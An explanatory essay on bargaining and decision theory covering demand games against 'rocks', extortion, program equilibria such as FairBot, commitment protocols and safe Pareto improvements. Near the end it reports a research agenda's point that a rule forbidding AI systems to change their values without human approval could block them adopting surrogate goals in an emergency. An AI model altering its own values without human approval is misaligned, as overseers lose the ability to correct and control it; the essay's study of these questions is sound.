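In practice some disguises will work. Let e be the probability that an opponent who chose $9 manages to look natural. The player concedes whenever a 9 looks natural, and with probability y when it looks chosen. The opponent's chance of getting $9 is then e + (1 − e)y. To keep his average below $5, this must be less than 5/9, so:

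**y < (5/9 − e)/(1 − e)**

| Chance that a disguise works | Most often she can concede when a 9 looks chosen |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 25% | 41% |
| 40% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

She can therefore tolerate quite poor detection. Even if half of all disguises succeed, she can give way to every 9 that looks natural, as long as she almost always refuses the 9s that don't.

Refusing the others so often matters because her test may also mistake natural rocks for disguised players. Suppose a quarter of disguises work and a fifth of natural rocks fail the test. She gets $1 from each natural rock that passes and about $0.41 from each that fails, for an average of $0.88, well above the $0.56 she would get without a test. But if natural rocks pass no more often than disguised players do, she learns nothing from the test and can again get at most $0.56.

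Once e, the share of disguises that work, is above 5/9, she can't concede to every demand for 9 that looks natural. If she refuses everyone who seems to have chosen his demand, she can concede to the rest with a probability below 5/(9e). That limit is about 69% when 80% of disguises work, and 5/9 when they all work, the same as if she hadn't checked.

The calculation treats e as given, but opponents will work on their disguises if success pays, just as Gauthier's straightforward maximisers had reason to practise looking trustworthy. Evidence that is expensive to fake protects her. If a disguise costs c dollars and she refuses everyone she catches, demanding $9 is worth 9e − c to the opponent, which is less than $5 when e is below (5 + c)/9. If the disguise costs $1, she can tolerate a success rate of up to 67%. If it costs more than $4, even a perfect disguise doesn't pay, because the opponent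 gains only $4 by getting $9 instead of $5.

### Why no agent does best in every game

Even a player with a perfect test can lose to a rock. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* proves that some fixed player beats any agent X at one of two tasks, and a small extension of the proof shows by how much. Let q be the probability that X names $1 against a natural $9 rock:

- When the opponent is X, a $9 rock averages 9q dollars. A second copy of X averages at most $5, because the game is symmetrical. The rock is ahead by at least 9q − 5.
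- When the opponent is a $9 rock, X averages q dollars and a $1 rock gets $1. The $1 rock is ahead by 1 − q.

| How often X names $1 against a $9 rock | Least lead of a $9 rock when playing X | Lead of a $1 rock when playing a $9 rock |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.00 | $0 |
| 60% | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 56% | $0 | $0.44 |
| 0% | none | $1.00 |

Every agent therefore earns at least $0.40 less than some rock at one of the tasks. An agent who concedes 60% of the time keeps the gap at $0.40, but anyone who fixes his demand at $9 then averages $5.40. To discourage such demands, the agent must concede slightly less than 5/9 of the time, which widens the gap to about $0.44.

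An agent who follows LDT has cause to regret her theory when she plays against another LDT follower who concedes to natural rocks. She would earn more if someone had built her from the start to name $9, for reasons unconnected with this game. Rewriting herself now doesn't help, because her opponent can see that she did it for the money. The proof was aimed at the common belief that an LDT follower never has cause for such regret, because she can always act as a better theory would.

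One reader objected that a rational agent only has to do as well as anyone else would in her place, and doesn't have to match her opponent. The essay's author correctly replied that each half of the proof compares two players who face the same opponent. But the opponent changes between the halves. The table below shows how several players do against each of two opponents, and their average result if both opponents are equally likely.

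| Player | Against someone who follows the refusal rule | Against a natural $9 rock | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 rock | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $5 rock | $5.00 | $0 | $2.50 |
| $9 rock | $4.95 | $0 | $2.48 |
| Follows the refusal rule | $5.00 | $0.55 | $2.78 |
| Concedes fully to natural rocks only | $5.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |

Neither player in the bottom two rows does best against every possible opponent, but in this mixture each does better than any of the rocks. Another reader compared the proof to calling a lottery ticket a rational purchase because it happened to win.

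### Whether the proof uses unfair problems

A reader also objected that playing against someone who concedes to natural rocks isn't a fair problem. If two players both name $9, she will give $9 to the one who is a natural rock and refuse the one who chose that number, so their payoffs depend on how they came to act as they did. The reader thought this no more interesting than a game that pays $100 to anybody who has never followed LDT and nothing to anybody who has.

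The author answered that if a game against a follower of LDT is unfair, then LDT ought to count as an unfair agent. It could not then be called the best theory for fair problems, because it would be ineligible for the comparison. They proposed choosing a class of allowable problems, and allowing an agent only if playing against it is one of those problems. The proof then applies to every allowable agent.

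Both sides are partly right. The objection excludes the player in the bottom row of the last table, who looks at where a 9 came from, but not a player who treats every 9 alike. The result of a game against her depends only on her opponent's behaviour, so it is a fair problem in the ordinary sense, and she still loses to one rock or the other. So limiting the contest to fair problems doesn't produce a theory that always wins.

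The author suggested that one response would be to give up the idea that rational agents win and define rationality as following LDT. The proof would then no longer count against the theory, but this would also remove the main argument for preferring LDT to CDT, which is that LDT's followers do better.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, offers a way to keep success as the standard without requiring a theory to win every time. Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests treatments by varying one thing and measuring the result. If we vary the act in Newcomb's problem and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes does better. If we vary the agent's theory instead, the prediction varies too, and agents whose theory recommends taking one box do better. EDT passes this second test in the standard version of the problem but fails it when both boxes are transparent,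 so Greene looks for theories whose success carries over from one problem to the next.

For agents with limited time and ability, Greene would rank theories by a weighted average of their results over a stated set of problems. The lottery ticket does badly on this test. The $9 rock does better than an even split only if more than 5/9 of its opponents give way. But the ranking can depend on the weights. Random refusal ranks above conceding if fewer than 90% of the opponents described earlier are natural rocks, and below it if more are. People who accept Greene's method can therefore reach opposite rankings if they disagree about how common natural rocks are.

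Greene also excludes tests in which the rewards essentially refer to the theory an agent uses. The hundred-dollar game is clearly such a test. A borderline case is a game against someone who asks why the other player demanded $9, but who would refuse causal and evidential decision theorists alike if they had fixed their demands to exploit her.

### At least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky has proposed a more modest standard than winning everywhere. He did so in the discussion of *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a November 2024 essay on whether to vote for a worse candidate to punish a better one, after a reader asked how a threat differs from an ordinary bargaining position. He said there was no formal paper on extortion, partly because too many problems remained unsolved, but offered some observations.

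One argument was that a person offered a trade would rather the whole interaction took place, since she may profit from it, while a target of extortion would rather it didn't. People therefore have reason to make themselves easy to trade with and hard to threaten.

Another was that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock. Behaving like a rock is simple and takes little effort, so an agent that does worse should just do what the rock does. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, for opponents who want to punish particular ways of making decisions and will accept a loss to do so.

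A serious criticism of always giving the best reply is that it can earn less than a fixed demand. Against people who demand $9 only when it pays, a rock with a fixed demand of $5 gets $5, while a player who always concedes gets $1, even though she has more information than the rock and more ways to use it.

But the refusal rule also fails the standard if we apply it to one opponent at a time. Against a natural $9 rock, a follower of the rule averages $0.55, while a $1 rock gets $1. Yudkowsky's exception doesn't cover this case, because a natural rock isn't punishing anybody. The follower passes only if we judge her policy across all the opponents she might have met, and that result again depends on how many of them are rocks.

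### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

Yudkowsky illustrated his standard with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player has a third option, "Nuke", that makes both of them lose 100. *Blackmail, nukes and the prisoner's dilemma*, an earlier essay, credits him with this way of modelling blackmail. In that essay, a Baron's tactic is to defect if a Countess cooperates and to nuke if she does anything else. If she knows this and cares only about the consequences, she cooperates and he gets his best possible result.

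The other payoffs can be any that form a prisoner's dilemma, such as these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other nukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 | −100, −100 |
| **Defects** | 15, 2 | 5, 5 | −100, −100 |
| **Nukes** | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody has a reason to nuke a rock that always defects. An extorter threatens to nuke only because he predicts that his target will respond by cooperating. A rational agent should therefore build in the ability to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which gives it 10 instead of 5, but not the ability to respond to such threats.

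In May 2025, *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* challenged this argument on LessWrong, an online forum. It described an extorter who has a reason to nuke the rock. He wants everyone to see that turning yourself into a rock won't save you, so that his other victims keep surrendering. To show this, he is willing to destroy a rock occasionally and suffer the same damage himself. He has become a rock too, one that always plays the aggressive move in a game like Chicken. The author asked whether a follower of LDT would defy him and suffer the nuclear exchange or sensibly cooperate.

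The challenge refutes the claim that nobody could have a reason to nuke a rock. Yudkowsky's argument works for a single isolated encounter, but the extorter's reason comes from his encounters with other people. The older essay *Blackmail, continued* describes threateners who use the same tactic, offering everyone a deal and occasionally taking someone who refuses to trial. Refusing doesn't make a person immune, because the threateners can make an example of her.

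The same essay also describes a weakness in the tactic. Perfectly rational people who could read one another's minds would realise that punishing a follower of UDT has no effect on what anyone else does. Punishing someone as an example works only on people who can't tell why she refused, or who might still imitate her.

The extorter also loses heavily when opponents refuse. If a share v of his opponents give in and the rest refuse, he averages 15v − 100(1 − v), or 115v − 100. This is more than the 10 he would get from mutual cooperation only if v is above 110/115, or about 95.7%. Two extorters who meet will destroy each other, so even if everyone else surrenders, the tactic beats mutual cooperation only while fewer than about 4.3% of his opponents are extorters.

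One reply to the challenge described a more careful extorter, who leaves alone any rock that always defects and cooperates with others of his own kind. He avoids the losses that come from making examples, but a victim can escape him by turning herself into such a rock, which gets her 5 instead of the 2 she gets by surrendering. When this extorter meets the original one, neither gives in and both suffer the nuclear exchange.

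### Has he noticed players like her?

In another reply, the extorter's origin is unknown. He may be an extorter by nature, or he may have become one because he foresaw that his target would give in, and then hidden the evidence. In the second case, he would have cooperated with a target who was going to resist. Let x be the probability that an opponent is a natural extorter, and suppose that all the others can predict the target perfectly. With the payoffs above, nuking extorters and cooperating with everyone else is worth 10(1 − x) − 100x. Always cooperating is worth 2, because everyone who can predict the target will become an extorter. Resisting is better when 10 − 110x > 2, which means x < 8/110, or 7.27%. The reply gives the same figure, and its author expected natural extorters to be much rarer than that.

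This is far below the 90% in the demand game because a player who resists a natural extorter loses 102, while one who refuses a $9 rock loses a dollar.

The challenger later pointed to Samin's rule as an answer. Under this rule, the target would cooperate with a probable extorter some of the time, but resist often enough to keep the extorter's average payoff below 10. With these payoffs, she can cooperate just under 95.7% of the time. She then averages about −2.4 against an extorter she can't influence, compared with 2 if she always cooperated and −100 if she always resisted. Anyone who can foresee her response does better by cooperating with her than by becoming an extorter.

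But an extorter may be neither natural nor responsive to her. Another reader asked how to classify an extorter who expects nearly all his opponents to be causal decision theorists, who surrender, and who accepts the risk of occasionally meeting someone who resists. Under Samin's answer to the boulder objection, this is a threat, because he became an extorter expecting some agents to yield. Her refusal still wouldn't change his behavior. Suppose 97% of his opponents give in and 3% always resist. He averages 11.55, so he gains by extorting and has no reason to stop. Each player who resists him gets −100 when she could have had 2 by giving in.

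If the share who resist rises from 3% to 5%, the extorter's average drops to 9.25 and he no longer gains from extortion. So whether a player should resist depends less on whether the extorter chose to be one than on whether enough players will decide as she does, and whether he will notice. If she can't count on the others, she would prefer to promise to resist only if they promise too.

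## Making commitments conditional on the other side's, up to 2026

A promise to resist only if others promise too can leave everyone waiting for someone else to go first. Economists and computer scientists have studied a setting where nobody has to go first, because each player writes a program to act for them, and each program can read the other before it moves.

### Programs that read each other

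*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on the fact that a computer can both run a program and compare its text with other texts. Suppose two people each send a program to play the prisoner's dilemma. As before, both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Both people send the same program, which cooperates if the other program matches it word for word and otherwise defects.

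Both players get 2. If either player sends a different program, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, a set of programs where no player gains by changing only their own. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that this doesn't require an unusual decision theory. The program a player sends causes the other program to react, so a player who follows CDT and expects the other side to send the matching program will send it too.

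Two such programs defect against each other if one has an extra space or is written in a different programming language. To avoid this, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, whose choice depends on what the other program will do and not on how it is written. FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), the axioms that proof-based UDT also uses, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

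### Why two FairBots cooperate

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents (2016)* explains why two FairBots can cooperate rather than search until they run out of time and then defect, even though neither has an instruction to take the first step.

The explanation depends on Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what PA can prove about its own proofs. Take any statement S. If PA can prove "if PA proves S, then S is true", then PA can prove S. Vladimir Slepnev first used the theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate:

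1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.
2. If PA proves A, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if PA proves B, then A is true.
3. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so both are true.
4. PA can establish step 3 for itself by working through the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

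The result depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two of these programs will defect against each other if they can search for long enough, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the argument above with cooperation and defection exchanged.

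A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. The 2016 paper proved that two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists how high the limit must be as an open problem.

Another approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. Oesterheld (2018) developed this in *Robust program equilibrium* as a less demanding alternative to searching for proofs. Two programs that always did this would simulate each other forever, so each has to cooperate without simulating a small part of the time. If that happens 5% of the time, a chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. But a program that always defects then gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10 against such a program, slightly more than the 1 it would get against FairBot. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based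 Program Equilibria* that these programs, unlike those that look for an exact copy, treat any two opponents alike if they act alike.

### Why it pays to be readable

In the demand game, a player gains by showing that nothing can change his demand. Against FairBot, he gains by making it easy to prove that he will cooperate:

| The opponent's program | FairBot's move | The opponent gets |
|---|---|---|
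| Another FairBot | Cooperates | 2 |
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | 2 |
| Always defects | Defects | 1 |
| Cooperates, but FairBot can't prove it | Defects | 0 |

Being designed to cooperate doesn't help a program in the last row. Barasz and colleagues describe a slower version of FairBot whose cooperation is harder to prove. If it is slow enough, it fails to reach mutual cooperation with any program of the type they study that defects against unconditional defectors. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage of programs like FairBot, because it gives others a reason both to cooperate and to be easy to read.

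The advantage comes from defecting when in doubt. The program that cooperates unless it proves its opponent will defect can lose even to an unconditional defector. If it can check only proofs of up to 10 characters, it can't prove that the defector will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. An opponent that plans to defect against such a program gains by making its defection hard to prove.

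FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues prefer a variant, PrudentBot, which requires a second proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against the program that always cooperates. To make this seem less harsh, they compare that program to a cold virus that happens not to have made its host seriously ill, and whose host has no reason to repay it by infecting his friends.

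Each side must be able to verify that the program it reads is the one that will run. A player can refuse to send a readable program, but can then expect FairBot to defect.

### Sharing $10 between programs

Conditional programs help much less in deciding who gets more of a fixed sum. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any achievable result that gives each player at least as much as the others can hold him to. In the demand game, a player can name $10 and leave the other with nothing, so the theorem allows every division of the money. For example, both players could send a program that names $9 for the first player and $1 for the second if the two programs match, and names $10 if they differ. The second player then cannot get more than $1.

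FairBot has a similar difficulty. Suppose a program names $5 if it can prove that the other side will name $5 or less, and otherwise names $10. Two such programs split the money equally, by the same argument as for two FairBots. But if one of them meets a program that names $7 if it can prove that the other will name $3 or less, and otherwise names $10, both get nothing. The first program never names $3 or less, so the second finds no proof and names $10. The first then finds no proof either and also names $10. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their programs turn other games into bargaining problems but do not solve those problems.

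It also matters who writes their program first. If one player can read the other's program before writing his own, he can send a fixed demand of $9 to any program that would concede to it. Players who would have raced to commit then race to publish a program instead.

A side can avoid being locked into a clash by making a demand that lapses if the other side has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, considers this for two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but can check on each other only after a delay. If one system knows that the other will withdraw when their demands clash, it can exploit this by demanding more. Each may therefore prefer a demand that never lapses.

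### A commitment that comes back

The boomerang protocol tries to solve this by letting everyone withdraw, but in a fixed order. Players register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each one arrived. Three rules apply:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. Before the delay ends, the player files a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
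3. A decision may depend on what happens to another commitment only if the other one's delay ends first.

Suppose the delay is one minute, and two drivers are playing Chicken. If they crash, each loses 100. If only one swerves, the swerver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to going straight at 0:01, and Bob does the same at 0:02 because he hasn't seen her commitment. Normally they would crash. Here, Bob files a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. Alice keeps hers, so Bob swerves.

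A fourth rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob, if he allows it. He offers to stop if she does, declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. She then gains 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20.

In the $10 race, two players who both commit to $9 would no longer get nothing, because the second to publish would withdraw and accept $1. If each is equally likely to publish first, a player facing someone who commits gets $5 on average by committing and $1 by waiting. A player facing someone who waits gets $9 by committing and $5 by waiting. Both players therefore commit, and each averages $5 instead of the $1.80 without the protocol.

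But the first player to publish now gets $8 more than the second, so both have a reason to race for the earlier publication time and might pay for faster connections. Suppose each secretly chooses how much to spend, and the one who spends more always publishes first. Economists call this an all-pay auction. In equilibrium, each player spends $4 on average, which leaves each with an average of $1, even less than in the original race.

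The protocol is meant to limit racing to the start. If players could end the delay early, they would race to do that too. They might also hurry to file their sealed decisions, because filing quickly would suggest that they did not intend to withdraw. The proposal therefore sets an earliest time for filing.

Both sides must be able to verify who published first, and neither should be able to prove its decision early. A player might get around the second condition by announcing his decision and paying a trusted agent to seal and file it. Bob could also keep his commitment unconditionally, hoping that Alice will back down, or make a commitment somewhere else that the authority can't cancel. The protocol doesn't constrain him unless enough other people use it and penalise those who don't.

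### Revising a policy after thinking of something new

A commitment can also go wrong because the agent who made it had never thought of some possibility. In July 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked in *Open-minded updatelessness* what an updateless agent should do when she becomes aware of such a possibility.

In this version of Chicken, the other driver chooses first and Alice sees his choice. A normal driver predicts her policy perfectly and makes the best reply to it, while a "crazy" driver goes straight whatever her policy is. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, −1 if she gives way and −10 if they crash.

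At first, Alice hasn't thought of crazy drivers, so she adopts a policy of always going straight. Then the other driver goes straight too, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. If she is *closed-minded*, she keeps to her policy. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the beginning, and adopts the policy that would have been best given those beliefs. She is still updateless, because she only corrects her starting beliefs to include a possibility she had missed, and doesn't treat the other driver's choice as evidence that he is crazy.

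If Alice gives way whenever the other driver goes straight, she always gets −1, because normal drivers foresee this and go straight. If she always goes straight, she loses 10 times the probability that he is crazy. Giving way is therefore better if that probability is above 1/10. Suppose she decides it should have been 20%:

| Alice's approach | Against a normal driver | Against a crazy driver | Average |
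|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She does better on average by being open-minded, but a normal driver can exploit her. He goes straight because he knows this will make her think of crazy drivers and give way. If she were closed-minded, he would swerve.

Macé and colleagues also consider an agent who revises her policy unless doing so would let someone exploit her. In this example she would always go straight and average −2. They show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best on her revised starting beliefs. They think following that policy matters more.

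How easily others can exploit Alice depends on how she assigns probabilities to new ideas. If she considers a crazy driver and a normal one equally likely, she gives way. If she puts the probability of a crazy driver at 5%, she keeps going straight, and a normal driver gains nothing by suggesting to her that he might be crazy. Opponents therefore have a reason to draw her attention to possibilities whose probability she will overestimate.

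Open-mindedness is a change in how one agent reasons, so it places no constraint on anyone else. But an open-minded agent's policy can deter the other side only if they can verify how she would revise it. Macé and colleagues suggest that a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate and therefore a more effective commitment. An open-minded agent might therefore choose to become closed-minded.

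### Making a clash less costly

People who can't agree on who should give way may still agree that a fight would be wasteful. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. For example, two AI systems might agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent.

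The parties can reach such an agreement without sharing an idea of fairness, or even having consistent expectations. If two players in the $10 race each expect the other to give way, both would turn down an equal split, but both would welcome a promise that they would get something instead of nothing if they clashed.

The danger is that a cheaper clash gives them more reason to make large demands. Suppose they agree beforehand that each will get $3 if two $9 demands clash:

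| | Other waits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Waits** | $5, $5 | $1, $9 |
| **Commits** | $9, $1 | $3, $3 |

Committing is now better whatever the other player does. It pays $9 instead of $5 if the other player waits, and $3 instead of $1 if the other player commits. So both players commit and get $3 each. If they would otherwise have waited and split the money equally, the agreement has cost them $2 each.

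If they would otherwise have raced, $3 is still more than the $1.80 they would have averaged. A smaller fallback can leave them worse off than having none:

| Each gets after a clash | Average if each still commits 80% of the time | Chance that each commits after adjusting | Average after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.80 | 80% | $1.80 |
| $0.50 | $2.12 | 89% | $1.44 |
| $1 | $2.44 | 100% | $1.00 |
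| $3 | $3.72 | 100% | $3.00 |

Any fallback helps if the players keep making the same demands (second column), but a fallback below $1.80 does harm once they adjust their demands. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

### Improving every outcome together

One way to keep demands the same is to improve the other outcomes too, so that the players' options compare exactly as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, do this with a *token game*. The players first commit to what they will really do and pay after each combination of token moves. They then choose their token moves, which have no effect in themselves.

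In their example of Chicken, the second driver has an extra option, "Concede", that always gives him 0 and the first driver 8. He would never choose it in the original game, because he gets at least 1 by swerving. But the drivers can agree to use it and share the gains:

| Moves | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
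| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first driver's token is "dare" and the second's is "swerve", the second driver really concedes and the first pays him 3 out of the 8. Every payoff in the token game is halfway between the original payoff and 5, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they choose independently and follow the same strategy, each dares one time in six in either game, but their average payoff rises from 2.67 in the original game to 3.83 in the token game.

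This method doesn't work in the $10 race. Unless both players commit, they split the whole $10, so neither can get more without the other getting less. To keep the players' reasons for choosing the same, the method has to multiply each player's payoffs by one constant and add another. If this leaves payoffs of $1, $5 and $9 unchanged, it must leave $0 unchanged too.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose selling a stake in the result to an outsider, and this does work in the $10 race. Suppose the players agree that if their demands clash, the outsider gets the $10 they would otherwise waste. If each commits 80% of the time, they clash in 64% of games, so the outsider should be willing to pay $6.40 in advance. Each player then gets $3.20 more whatever happens, so he has no reason to change his demand, and his average rises from $1.80 to $5.00.

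But once the outsider has paid, the players would like to collude. If they both agree to wait, they get $8.20 each and the outsider gets nothing. An outsider who expects this won't pay for the stake. The scheme therefore works only if the outsider can verify that the players are choosing independently, and if the players trust each other to hand over the money.

For some agreements, detecting a breach afterwards is enough. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies such commitments, including disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain options. Detection protects the other side only if whoever breaks the promise then loses more than they gained by breaking it.

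### Whether each side will take part

DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda sets out research plans for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies worst-case risks from advanced AI. In one of its examples, two agents bargain over the values of a powerful AI system that will succeed them. One demands 50% of the influence over those values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it gets less.

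Each side could add a clause to its strategy. If the other side also has the clause and their demands clash, the two will struggle for control without using the device. If the other side doesn't have the clause, each will act as it originally intended. The demands are still 50% and 80%, but a clash is less disastrous.

An agent might still choose a higher demand in the first place because it expects the clause to protect it. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that could rule this out:

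- *Participation independence:* the agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side hadn't taken part.
- *Foreknowledge independence:* the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part.

Suppose a player in the $10 race expects most opponents to accept the $3 fallback, so he commits to demanding $9 before finding out whether this opponent would accept it. His demand doesn't depend on what she decides, so he meets the first condition. But he fails the second if knowing that she would refuse the fallback would have made him wait. She then faces a $9 demand that he wouldn't have made if the fallback had never existed.

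*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would prefer to take part. Its method leaves no agent worse off than if that agent had fully given in to the other side's demands. In the $10 race, giving in is worth $1, so each player would get at least $1 after a clash. But a guaranteed $1 is already enough to remove the last reason to wait, as the table of fallbacks shows. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the paper's algorithms invites exploitation because it offers a fallback unconditionally, and suggests offering it only to those who don't bargain harder as a result.

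To enforce that condition, each side has to verify what the other *would* have demanded without the fallback, as in Yudkowsky's 2013 compromise procedure. DiGiovanni suggests that a *surrogate goal* might be easier to check. An agent designs its successor to care about something new that the agent itself doesn't value, so that threateners target that instead of the agent's original goal. If the successor is just as likely to give in as before, threateners have no reason to change their demands, and the original goal doesn't suffer if they carry out a threat. The other side might then need to verify only that the successor has the new goal.

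The agent probably has to create the surrogate goal before making any other commitments. Otherwise it could make reckless demands, knowing that any retaliation would fall on something it didn't care about. This gives the Center a reason to act early, and it plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out such arrangements later. DiGiovanni also warns that a sensible-looking rule could accidentally prevent them. If developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when nobody is available to approve it.

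None of these arrangements constrains a player who refuses to take part. If only one player in the $10 race has agreed to a fallback, both still get nothing when their demands clash. If the player who hasn't agreed fixes his demand at $9 and the other can see it, she still has to decide whether to accept the remaining $1, and how often.
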